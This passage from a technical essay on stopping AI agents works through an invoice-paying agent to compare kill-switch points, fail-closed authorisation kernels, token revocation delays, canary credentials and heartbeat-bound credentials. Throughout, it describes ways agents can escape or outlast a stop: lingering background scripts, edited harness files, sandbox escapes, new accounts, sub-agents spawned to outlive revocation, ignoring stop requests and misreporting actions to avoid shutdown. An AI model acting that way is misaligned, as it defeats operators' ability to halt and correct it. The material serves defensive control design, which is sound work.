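Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, built a control around the same concerns. Their kernel is a separate program that must authorise each consequential action before the agent can take it. They argue that such a control needs four properties, each preventing a different failure.

The first is process separation. The kernel runs in its own process, and the agent cannot write to the kernel's code, settings, decision rules or stored data.

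The kernel must also be on the only path between the agent and the action. Otherwise the agent could act without asking the kernel, or use a tool that the kernel doesn't cover. Dobrin and Chmiel consider this the main difference between their kernel and other products. In Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the check runs inside the agent's own process. In another Microsoft design, a separate service makes the decision, but the agent's software still has to request the decision and follow it. Dobrin and Chmiel say theirs is the only shipped system they know of in which the agent can't skip the check or ignore the result. They are comparing their own product with its competitors, but whether the agent can bypass the check is a good question for any buyer to ask.

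The third property is that the system fails closed, meaning it refuses an action if the kernel is unreachable or its reply has an invalid signature. The agent won't start without a working kernel, and it halts consequential actions if the kernel disappears while the agent is running. A missing reply therefore doesn't count as permission, and an agent gains nothing by disabling the kernel.

The last property is signed evidence kept outside the system. The kernel records every action it allows in a log that outsiders can check, and the chain of entries is also signed with a key the kernel doesn't hold. If the kernel is compromised and approves everything, anyone with the operator's public key can compare each decision with the one the policy should have produced. Unlike the other three properties, this one detects a failure but doesn't prevent it. A bad payment, for example, would already have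 gone through by the time anyone checked the log.

The first two properties are close to Anderson's requirements that the monitor be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. His third requirement, complete testing, is only partly met. Dobrin and Chmiel used a verification tool to check every possible input to one small function, which decides whether to let requests through after the kernel has been failing. They tested the rest, including the policy rules and the signing of approvals, but did not prove it correct.

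The design also allows everything on a path when the path's list of patterns is empty, which looks risky. Some rules have to change while the system is running, and the kernel treats such changes as privileged and limits them. But Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the opposite default, where a system grants access only if something permits it, so an empty list would allow nothing.

### What the kernel's tests found

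Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel by connecting it to a program that can modify its own parts and having an adversary try to escape control. The adversary attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel blocked all 704 that targeted the protected core, which includes the policy and the kernel itself, and allowed the other 296, which were harmless changes elsewhere.

Turning on the kill switch in this design means setting the system's permitted level of autonomy to zero. With the switch on, the kernel refused all 300 further modifications, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate series of 6,240 authorisation requests, nothing bypassed the control, and the kernel refused even a request with genuine operator approval while the kill switch was on. This matches the factory rule that an emergency stop overrides every other function.

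The results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the kernel, the adversary and the system under test. No outside team has yet attacked a live deployment. The system was a deterministic world model, a program that always gives the same output for the same input, not a language-model agent. It ran on a replica of the production system as a precaution.

Dobrin and Chmiel also assumed, without testing it, that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key. In the invoice company, that would mean assuming the keys row of the table is safe. They confirmed the kernel's decisions but not whether the approved changes lasted. The test covered permission for new modifications, so it doesn't show what the switch would do to an action already under way.

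The 704 attempts came from a list of attack types that the kernel's own builders drew up. Zero successes would suggest a success rate below about 0.4% only if the attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, and an attacker who finds one method that works can use it every time. Anderson similarly argued that when a team the military hired to break into its computers fails, the security of the system is still unknown. The kernel's design is therefore better evidence than its score, since an engineer can check whether a particular deployment leaves the agent only one path.

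### Safety controllers in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have long separated the system that runs the plant from the system that shuts it down. A control system adjusts the valves and heaters from minute to minute. A second system, called the safety instrumented system, uses sensors, logic and shutdown valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Perez notes that in a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state.

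Engineers normally keep safety controllers separate from ordinary ones because the shutdown must also handle faults in ordinary control. If both relied on the same sensor or program, a single fault could disable both. For the invoice agent, the harness is the ordinary controller. A separate safety program could count payments from the bank's records and revoke the token if the hourly total passed a limit. It shouldn't take the total from the ledger, because the agent writes it.

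Putting a kill switch on separate equipment doesn't guarantee that the agent can't reach it, since somebody has to program that equipment. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. Any route for updating a safety controller is part of the shutdown mechanism and needs testing like the rest of it.

### Letting the agent stop itself

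Letting an agent trigger its own stop can be useful, as long as it can't prevent or undo a stop. One agent in the test by Shapira and colleagues agreed to stop but had no way to halt itself. A tool that revoked its token and ended its run would have let it stop itself. A person would still have to restart the agent, as with a factory emergency stop.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests giving an advanced AI system the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one would be deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable off switch just outside it. The outer one would be as strong as possible.

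The system's strongest goal is to shut down, but the switch is outside an inner sandbox. A system without dangerous abilities can't get out of this sandbox, so it does its work. If it becomes capable enough to get out, it reaches the switch and turns itself off. For example, the developers could set up a public web page and shut the system down as soon as anyone visits it. If the system ever gained unrestricted access to the web, it could visit the page and trigger the shutdown.

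Conitzer acknowledges weaknesses in the plan. If the builders make the inner sandbox too strong, the system might be unable to leave it but still able to manipulate the people it talks to. Operators might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and starting again, because they want the work done. A system also may not follow the goals it receives. One trained to complete every task might delay its shutdown until it had finished the work, perhaps making major changes in the world before then.

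The last problem is serious for current agents because some of them often ignore requests to stop. The proposal also makes shutdown depend on the system's preferences, which an out-of-band stop is meant to avoid. It is therefore best seen as an addition to a switch that people control, and Conitzer presents it as a failsafe to combine with other safety techniques.

The simpler version also has a drawback. If an agent can stop itself, a stranger can talk it into stopping, as happened with the impostor who took over one of Shapira and colleagues' agents. That may be acceptable for the invoice agent, because a false stop usually costs less than a forged payment, but this design would be a poor choice for an agent that has to keep a hospital's ventilation running.

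### What a fail-closed switch costs

If a gate sits on the agent's only path, the agent stops whenever the gate does. If the invoice agent and its gate are each down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and their outages never overlap, payments stop for about 86 minutes. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel has four checkpoints in front of it, each of which can refuse a request. Five components with the same failure rate could block payments for up to 3.6 hours a month.

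An attacker who can't get a forged payment past the gate may still be able to overload it, which stops all genuine payments. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that this is a real outage and leave it to the operator to manage. They haven't measured how the kernel performs under sustained heavy load, but its performance worsened in a short test with 100 simultaneous requests.

The gate can also delay or refuse good work even when it works properly. When handling 20 requests at a time, the kernel took half a second or longer on about one in a hundred, though it met a 10-millisecond limit in a separate check on the production machine. That delay hardly matters for an invoice, but it might for an agent that makes thousands of small requests. *Kairos* points out that a monitor often can't tell whether an action is what the user intended, so one that can only allow or refuse actions will sometimes block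 legitimate work or let an attack through.

After a few outages, somebody will probably suggest an override that lets payments continue while the gate is down. If the agent can use the override, or can cause the outage that activates it, the gate is no longer fail-closed. It is safer to let the clerk pay urgent invoices by hand on the bank's website, under a login the agent doesn't have. The company then has to keep someone on staff who knows how to do the agent's job.

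## Where in a deployment can an agent be cut off?

Somebody could cut off the invoice agent at several points between its harness and the bank. From the inside out, these are the harness loop, the process or container that the harness runs in, a gateway for tool calls, the network exit, the link to the model, the service that issues the agent's logins, and hardware that monitors the server from its own trust domain. Different people control each point, and cutting the agent off at any one of them leaves something running.

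The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the systems that run their models.

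### The loop and the process

The innermost stop is a flag that the harness checks before each call to the model. If the flag is set to "stop", the harness makes no more calls. This is the tidiest place to stop because the harness tracks the state of the run and can close open approval requests or pass the stop on to sub-agents. But the harness checks the flag only between steps, so a ten-minute tool call can delay the stop by ten minutes unless the harness can also interrupt the tool. The developers who run the harness control the flag, but an agent that can edit the harness's files can control it too.

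A server administrator can instead have the operating system end the harness. Linux can ask the program to exit, which gives it time to clean up but also lets it ignore the request. Linux can also end the program forcibly, without giving it a chance to respond.

Ending one process doesn't necessarily end the programs it has started. Suppose the agent wrote a small script that resubmits failed payments every minute and left it running in the background. The script can keep running after the harness stops, because it doesn't need the model. Ending a container ends every process inside it, so an administrator should normally end the whole container.

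Even then, programs outside the container may act on what the agent left behind. *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a security researcher's commentary in SC Media, mentions seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. In each, the boundary failed when a restricted agent interacted with trusted software outside its sandbox. The researcher concludes that the boundary must include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. At the invoice company, that would include the accounting software that uploads a folder of payment files each night.

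Containers also usually share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let an agent escape onto the host, where it may be able to interfere with the mechanism meant to shut it down. NVIDIA recommends running the sandbox in a virtual machine with its own kernel.

### The tool gateway

A tool gateway, usually on a separate machine, receives the harness's tool calls and forwards the ones it allows. At 14:10 the security team could remove the invoice agent's permission to pay, and the gateway would block the next payment. A gateway can be more selective than the other stops, for example by still letting the agent read the ledger and report what it had done.

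This works only if the gateway checks permission on every call. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand warn against checking permissions only at start-up. They describe a customer-support agent that relies on stored permissions. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component with broad access, the agent can still use sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time.

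The agencies present checking permissions only once as a way in for attackers, but it would also prevent a stop from working. If a run gets permission to make payments at 14:00 and nothing checks again, revoking that permission at 14:10 has no effect until the next run. NVIDIA likewise considers it inadequate to approve an exception to the sandbox's rules once and then let the agent repeat it without new approval.

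The payment sub-agent could still use its bank token to bypass the gateway. The company can prevent this by keeping the token in the gateway, which adds it to each payment after approving the call, so the sub-agent has no credential the bank would accept. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests using proxies this way so that agents never see the credentials.

A gateway also has to identify which agent to refuse. In another of the joint guidance's examples, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's access to financial systems and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's name. Once the company notices, it will want to cut off that agent without halting the rest. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, argues that giving each agent its own identity makes this possible.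 If the invoice agent shares an account with a payroll agent, refusing that account also stops payroll.

### The network exit

Cutting a machine's network access affects every program on it, including any background scripts, so nobody needs to know which tools the agent was using. The network team can do this by changing the rules of the firewall or proxy that controls which outside addresses the machine can contact.

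The NCSC recommends denying all connections by default and allowing only those the task needs. Heaton sets out its four levels of network restriction:

- At level 1, the agent has unrestricted internet access.
- At level 2, it can contact only an approved list of destinations.
- At level 3, it can contact only the service that runs its model.
- At level 4, it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

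The levels are mainly about containment, but they also affect how a company can stop the agent. At level 2, the network team can delete the bank from the list and leave everything else. At level 3, closing the one remaining connection cuts the agent off from both the model and the outside world. At level 4, there is no outside connection to close, so somebody has to stop the agent on the machine itself. Losing the network as a kill switch is a reasonable trade, since a disconnected agent can't pay anyone.

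The invoice agent can't go above level 2, because it has to pay suppliers. If a gateway made the payments, the agent's approved list could shrink to the gateway and the model's service.

Cutting off network access matters even for an agent that can only read. Heaton points out that an agent with access to private data can leak it by including it in the address of a web page it visits, perhaps because it read a document containing instructions to do so. Fetching a page can also confirm something or start a password reset on the site. A stop that removes only the payment tool would not prevent any of this.

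An agent can bypass some network restrictions. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a draft scheme that grades sandbox controls from 0 to 4 by strength. Grade 1 covers controls that a program can ignore, such as a proxy address stored in its settings. Software outside the program enforces grade 2 controls, but an operator can reconfigure them. The kernel enforces grade 3 controls, and nobody can undo them once they apply.

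A higher grade doesn't always make a better kill switch. A kernel rule fixed at launch may contain the agent very well, but the clerk needs a control that a person can change at 14:10. A firewall that an operator can reconfigure is more useful here, provided the agent can't log in as the operator.

Changing the rule may also not be enough, because many firewalls let existing connections continue, so the network team has to close those too. The payment sub-agent has to be cut off separately because its rented container has its own network exit at the cloud provider.

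### The link to the model

The company can also cut the agent off from its model by cancelling the key the harness uses or blocking the provider's address. The provider can cut off access from its end. The harness then receives an error instead of the next tool call.

Cutting the link to the model has an advantage over using a gateway, because the agent can no longer look for another route. When a gateway refuses a payment, the model can read the refusal and try something else, such as emailing a colleague to ask for the transfer. But cutting the link would not stop the background script or any tool call already under way, so a company also needs to cut the network or end the container. This supports the NCSC's advice to restrict network access as well as the link to the model.

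The agent can't restore a cancelled key, but its harness may have a backup model, or the agent may find another key in a file it can read. If every agent in the company shares the same key, cancelling it stops them all.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises separating, where possible, the place where the agent runs, the supporting infrastructure, and the service that runs the model. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape. If all three are on one machine, an escaped agent may also reach the model's keys and the gateway. Separating them limits what an escape exposes and gives the company connections between them that it can cut.

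The Hugging Face incident supports this advice. According to SC Media, OpenAI's models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure after they escaped their test environment. The models were running in a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, so the incident shows that such a breach is possible but not how likely it is in ordinary business use, such as paying invoices.

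### The identity provider

An identity provider checks who a user or program is and issues its logins. If the IT department disables the invoice agent's account at the identity provider, the agent can't use that account to log in again or get new tokens. This works wherever the agent is running, whereas ending a process or cutting a network connection affects only one place at a time. It also applies to the payment sub-agent in its rented container if both agents use the same account.

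Tokens the agent already has may keep working until they expire, and the identity provider can't control accounts it doesn't manage, such as a login the agent created on a supplier's website. Turner lists the kinds of access that the NCSC counts towards an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. They include keys for other software and for remote login, permissions granted through another account, and sessions that are already logged in. The company needs a list of its agent's access before an emergency, because disabling one account doesn't disable the others.

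An agent with enough privileges could undo this stop by creating another account. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now does so routinely because its developers get more done. An agent with that access may also be able to take down the service meant to stop it, unless the company deliberately excludes that service from the agent's access.

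ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent can also gain excessive privileges by accident, for example by inheriting a role set up for another purpose. They advise never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and limiting them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the invoice agent probably shouldn't pay anyone without a person's approval.

### Hardware that watches the server

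An agent that takes over a server's operating system can switch off the server's own firewall and hide processes from administrators. Some servers contain a second, smaller computer that doesn't depend on that operating system. It may be a network card with its own processor and memory that carries all the server's traffic, or a management chip that can cut the power. The owner can set up this hardware so that administrator rights on the server don't normally give control of it.

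NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the platform confines each agent to a sandbox isolated by the kernel and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The paper takes this description from NVIDIA's press release, so it is the company's claim and not a test result.

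The combination is sensible because the hardware is a backup if the sandbox fails. But the invoice agent could pay a forged invoice without leaving its sandbox. It would use an approved tool to send an ordinary payment to an approved address, so an alarm for attempted escapes wouldn't go off, and a person would have to order the quarantine. The hardware also protects only the machines that contain it, which may not include the one that runs the payment sub-agent.

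Quarantining a server cuts off everything else that runs on it. According to Turner, the NCSC's advice has a second four-level scale, for isolating computing resources. At one end, an agent shares a machine with other work and has no isolation, and at the other it runs on dedicated hardware. People will hesitate to quarantine the invoice agent's server if the payroll system also runs on it, but if the agent has dedicated hardware, they can act on a suspicion.

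### The invoice agent at 14:10

The table shows what each stop does to the invoice agent at 14:10, when the payment sub-agent still holds its own bank token. None of the stops recalls the queued payment.

| Where to cut | Who controls it | What halts at once | What continues | Could the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness loop | The developers who run the harness | Nothing mid-step; the main agent takes no further step | A tool call under way; the payment sub-agent, which has its own harness | Yes, if it can edit the harness's files |
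| Process or container | The server's administrators | Everything inside the container | Outside programs that act on its files; the payment sub-agent | Only with administrator rights or by escaping |
| Tool gateway | The security team | The calls it refuses | Payments sent straight to the bank; work on local files | Not normally, if it has a separate machine and account |
| Network exit | The network team, and the cloud provider for the rented container | New outside connections from that machine | Work on local files; perhaps connections already open | Yes, if the limit is only a setting that programs can ignore |
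| Link to the model | The company and the model's provider | New replies to every agent that uses the key | A tool call under way; background scripts | It can't restore the key, but it may find another |
| Identity provider | The IT department | New logins with that account | Tokens already issued; accounts it doesn't manage | Only if it can manage accounts |
| Separate hardware | The machine's owner | All network traffic to and from the server | Work on local files; the payment sub-agent | Not normally, unless it can update the hardware's software |

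The company could affect both agents with a single action only at the link to the model or at the identity provider, and acting at either might not stop a payment that is about to go out. The gateway would stop such a payment most directly if it held the bank token, which is a good reason to move the token there. The company could then refuse payments at the gateway, cancel the model key and end the containers, in that order. Refusing payments first would limit losses during the slower steps.

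The clerk controls none of these systems, and telephoning four departments takes time. A stop page could send the order to all the systems. The program behind it would be an attractive target because it would have power over the gateway, the network and the agent's accounts, so it should have permission only to turn things off. Anyone who broke into it could still stop the company's payments, but couldn't use it to restart a halted agent.

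Nobody is likely to be at work to stop the agent during the 02:00 run. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running experiments in office hours at first, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. The invoice company might therefore process the evening's post at nine the next morning until it has tested its stop controls.

### Why a stopped agent comes back

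Ending a process doesn't change the company's settings for what should be running, so the process may restart automatically. Many servers have a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they crash. Cloud platforms often keep a record of how many copies of a program should be running and start a replacement whenever the number falls short. These systems often can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. If the platform is set to keep one payment container running and an administrator ends that container at 14:10, a new one may be running a few seconds later and requesting a new bank token.

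To prevent a restart, the administrator therefore has to change the record of what should run, by setting the number of payment containers to zero and disabling the 02:00 schedule. The company could also keep a list of halted agents, which every program that launches agents must check first. A program that can't read the list should start nothing, which makes this a fail-closed version of the factory reset rule.

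If the administrator ends the container before blocking new ones, the platform has time to start a replacement. The administrator can prevent this by blocking new launches first.

It's hard to decide what counts as the same agent. A block on a program's file name doesn't stop a renamed copy. A block on the file's digital fingerprint, a code that software calculates from the file's contents, fails as soon as one character in the file changes. A block on the harness would stop every other agent that uses it. The company can do better by blocking something each new copy needs, such as the agent's identity or its key for the model. The block also has to cover sub-agents, or a new copy of the main agent could run under a sub-agent's identity.

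A restart can also bring back the original problem. If a forged invoice contained hidden instructions, they will still be in the log that a new harness resumes from. Before allowing a restart, somebody should check the agent's saved history or have the agent start without it.

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, lists restart prevention as a separate function of the AI Kill Switch it announced in November 2026. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the company claims a security team can terminate a misbehaving agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the organisation's network. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors an organisation's agents, and CrowdStrike said it was available immediately.

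These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and a customer would have to test them. On the invoice company's server, the three functions would cover the process, the restart and the network exit. Coverage of the rented container is less certain, because the switch can stop the payment sub-agent only if the customer has extended it to that container. A customer should also ask how the product detects an agent relaunched under another name, and whether an agent with administrator rights could disable it.

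Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. He has a point, since the clerk at the invoice company could order a stop at 14:10 only because the forged account number was visible. But knowing which agent to stop doesn't help much if the platform starts another when that one ends.

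The agent's own account of its work won't always provide that knowledge. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. They also describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

Turner reports that the NCSC therefore wants organisations to keep records from the sandbox, the proxies and the network as well as the agent's transcript, and to protect them from alteration. Most of the places where a company can cut an agent off can also produce such records. A gateway that could have blocked the forged payment can log it, whether or not the agent mentions it in the daily summary.

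## How quickly does revoking an agent's credentials take effect?

If somebody revokes the invoice agent's bank token at 14:10, payments stop only when the bank starts refusing the token. That could happen in less than a second or not until the token expires at 15:00, depending on how the bank checks tokens.

### How an agent gets a token and loses it

Many online services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0. In the bank's case, one server (the issuer) would hand out tokens, and a separate payment service would accept them. The process has four steps:

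1. The company registers the agent's harness with the issuer and gives it permission to pay suppliers.
2. The harness proves its identity to the issuer and receives an access token, which is valid for a fixed time. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens later.
3. The harness attaches the access token to each payment request, and the payment service checks it before paying.
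4. When the access token expires, the harness uses the refresh token to get another. Nobody at the company has to do anything.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel a token early. The software holding the token sends it to the issuer with a request to invalidate it. The issuer refuses the request if it didn't issue the token to that software.

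This works well when a user logs out or uninstalls an app, but it is awkward for a kill switch because the agent's own harness holds the token. Either a separate stop program would need a copy of the harness's login, or the bank would have to revoke the token on its own authority, which the standard allows. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, is closer to what the clerk needs. It would let a security tool ask the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more.

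The delay also depends on which token the issuer revokes. Under the 2013 standard, issuers must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the ability to revoke access tokens is only recommended. If the bank's issuer can revoke only refresh tokens, the agent can't renew its access after a revocation, but its current access token still works until 15:00.

The issuer's reply can also be misleading. The issuer reports success even for an invalid token, since such a token needs no revoking. A stop program that sends the wrong token, perhaps from an out-of-date list, would get the same reply as if it had sent the right one.

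### Asking the issuer or trusting the signature

The payment service can check with the issuer whether each token it receives is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this check. If the service checks every time, the first payment attempted after the revocation fails. The standard also lets services save the answers to reduce traffic, but a service that reuses answers for 60 seconds could keep making payments for up to 60 seconds after the revocation.

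Alternatively, the token can carry its own permissions and expiry time, along with the issuer's digital signature. The payment service then checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is quick and works when the issuer is down, but the signature proves only that the issuer approved the token in the past. As API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, puts it, "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild". To refuse the token early, the service needs newer information from outside the token.

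Some systems bind a token to a secret key that only the agent holds, so that someone who steals the token can't use it. As API Evangelist points out, this doesn't stop the agent from using a token whose authority is out of date, because the agent still has the key.

For a signed token that the service checks by itself, the worst case is:

**access after revocation = remaining life of the token + clock error + delay in spreading the news**

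Clock error matters because a payment service whose clock is five seconds slow will accept the token for five seconds too long. The delay also matters, because a large issuer may have several servers, and one that hasn't yet received the revocation could issue a new token that is valid for its full lifetime.

Ignoring clock error and delay, an agent that makes two calls a second could make up to 7,200 more calls if its credentials are revoked just after it receives a token with a 60-minute lifetime. With a five-minute lifetime, the maximum is 600 calls, and with a 30-second lifetime it is 60. The invoice agent's token has 50 minutes left at 14:10, so at that speed the agent could make 6,000 more calls.

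### Limiting the number of uses

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) makes the same calculation and concludes that expiry times designed for people are too long for software. In one minute, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000.

Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token before it has to ask for another. In a simulation, an agent made 100 calls per time step after the issuer had revoked its permission. The number of unauthorised calls depended on the method of revocation:

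- 6,000 when the token expired after 60 steps;
- 2,400 when the system checked the permission every 23 steps;
- 500 when the issuer sent out the revocation and it took five steps to arrive;
- 50 when the token was good for only 50 calls.

These results follow from the settings, so they confirm the arithmetic but give little evidence of how a real system would perform. The ranking also changes between scenarios. When a burst of odd behaviour triggered the revocation, checking every ten steps allowed about 11 unauthorised calls, while sending out the revocation allowed 108.

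Still, a use limit has the advantage that a faster agent just reaches it sooner. The payment service has to keep the count, since an agent that kept its own could ignore it. A use limit doesn't restrict how much harm each use can do, however. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could use its remaining calls for whatever does the most damage. For the invoice agent, a single large payment might be enough, so its token also needs a limit on the amount.

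### Okta's kill switch

Okta sells a product for managing the identities of AI agents, with a feature it calls a kill switch. According to Okta's support page as of June 2026, the switch is entirely manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

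Suppose the invoice company relied on this switch, and the administrator started at 14:10 and disabled the last item at 14:20. The agent could use its 60-minute token until 15:00, even if the administrator took until 14:55, because the token doesn't need renewing before then. With five-minute tokens, the agent might renew just before 14:20 and lose access at 14:25, so every minute the administrator delays adds about a minute of access.

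The administrator can avoid most of this by revoking the existing tokens too, if the services that accept them check for revocation. As with restarts, it's best to block new tokens before revoking the old ones. Disabling the authorization server may be a harder decision because any other agent that gets its tokens there will lose them too.

When Okta wrote the page, unusual behaviour by an agent couldn't trigger the switch, though Okta planned to add automatic triggers. Okta advised customers who needed a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the administrator. A company estimating how quickly the switch takes effect should therefore count both the time someone needs to read an alert and find the instructions, and the token's remaining life.

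### Using bait to trigger a revocation

A canary credential is a fake key or password that has no legitimate use. If someone tries to use it, something is probably wrong, so the system can revoke their access without waiting for a person.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested the speed of revocation in November 2026 on agents trying to steal records from a mock service. In one test, the gateway revoked three attacking agents' access as soon as each used the bait, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the gateway had served it. These times mostly show how long the agents took to use the bait. The gateway denied 58 later requests from those agents while others kept their access. In a separate cloud test, the gateway refused an attacker's valid token within 303 milliseconds of the attacker starting to log in to a decoy server.

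The gateway could act this fast because it blocked the client regardless of which token the client presented. It didn't have to wait for a token to expire or for another service to be notified of the revocation.

The bait added less protection than these figures suggest. In a comparison of 60 sessions, an agent stole the records in all 20 where Ghifiardi left a real security hole open. It stole none in the 20 where Ghifiardi had closed the hole, and none in the 20 where Ghifiardi had closed the hole and added bait. The bait usefully identified the attacker in 19 of those last 20 sessions, but closing the hole had already prevented the theft. The three agents in the first test would also have failed without bait, because they were sending requests to an address that didn't exist.

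In another test, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent by mistake. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the bait and used that instead. People who set traps usually assume that honest users have no reason to touch them, but a language model may do so anyway. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block in these tests. This seems sensible for the invoice company, where the clerk could review the case before the agent resumes. The tests were small and used models far weaker than the leading ones, so they don't show how often a stronger agent would take the bait.

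### Why a sub-agent should not outlast its parent

The payment sub-agent has authority only because the invoice agent delegated some of its own. If the sub-agent's token could outlast the invoice agent's, an agent about to lose access could get round the deadline by starting a sub-agent at 14:59 with a token valid until 16:00.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives a sub-agent only the unexpired permissions that every agent above it also holds. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) similarly requires a sub-agent's services, actions and expiry time to fall within its parent's.

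These limits don't necessarily help when someone revokes the parent's token early. Suppose the invoice agent's token expires at 15:00 and the sub-agent's at 14:55, as the rule allows. If the bank checks only the sub-agent's token, revoking the invoice agent's token at 14:10 still leaves the sub-agent with 45 minutes of access. To prevent this, the bank has to check the whole chain of tokens, or the sub-agent's access has to depend on something the parent keeps supplying.

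### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, takes the second approach. It works like a dead man's switch for a whole tree of agents:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. A sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the request with its own key.
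3. The service checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age. It needs only its own clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't have to contact the issuer.

The operator stops the tree of agents by stopping the heartbeat, and no message has to reach the sub-agents or the bank. The maximum age of a heartbeat is 30 seconds, but the service measures age in ten-second steps, so a heartbeat can be almost 40 seconds old before the service rejects it. Sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds plus any clock error. Deochake measured 70 seconds when the service's clock was 30 seconds slow.

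In one test, Deochake built a tree of 49 agents in four levels and killed the one at the top. The other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds, under the calculated limit of 20. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its limit of 8.

Another test used five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake killed their parent, the agents made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds with ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. Both groups made roughly four calls a second, so the ordinary tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls over the full hour.

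Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement, comparing 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token. The improvement over a five-minute token is 7.5-fold, and a 30-second token would expire before the 40 seconds were up. But 30-second tokens would require agents to reach the issuer twice a minute, which the heartbeat doesn't.

The 40 seconds start only when the operator stops the parent. A parent whose misbehavior goes unnoticed keeps signing heartbeats. If the platform restarts the parent automatically, the heartbeats may resume. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can forge heartbeats until every service receives a new public key, so Deochake assumes that secure hardware protects the key. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) likewise makes the time limit depend on assumptions about clocks and keys. A company could reduce some of these risks by having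 a control-plane program send the heartbeats, so that no agent can keep itself running.

### Withdrawing one delegation

Agents sometimes have more than one parent. Suppose the invoice agent and the payroll agent both use a third agent to check bank account details. The company wants to cut off the invoice agent and everything that depends on it, but the payroll agent still needs the account checker.

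*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) treats each delegation as a link in a network. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one chain of valid links connects it to a trusted starting point, here the company. If the company withdraws its delegation to the invoice agent, the payment sub-agent loses its authority because its only chain ran through that link. The account checker keeps its authority because it still has a chain through payroll.

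Simpler methods can stop too much or too little. Cutting off everything below the invoice agent would also stop the account checker, and perhaps payroll with it. Cutting off only the agents in the company's own register could miss a sub-agent in another organisation's system.

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 recorded runs of multi-agent workflows. VERA kept the shared agent authorized in all 320 cases where the agent had another valid source of authority but a full cascade would have cut it off. That result follows from VERA's definition of authority, so the test mainly shows that the software applies the definition correctly.

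The software also has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. Suppose the company withdraws both delegations to the account checker at once. If the software evaluated each withdrawal separately, it would find the other delegation still in place and leave the account checker with its authority.

In an emergency, sparing a shared agent may be a mistake. If the account checker has read the forged invoice and picked up hidden instructions from it, its link to payroll is dangerous. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking an entire agent is appropriate in some cases, such as when a key is stolen. VERA also determines only which agents should lose their authority, not how quickly the revocation reaches the services that have to refuse them.

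### When is a revocation complete?

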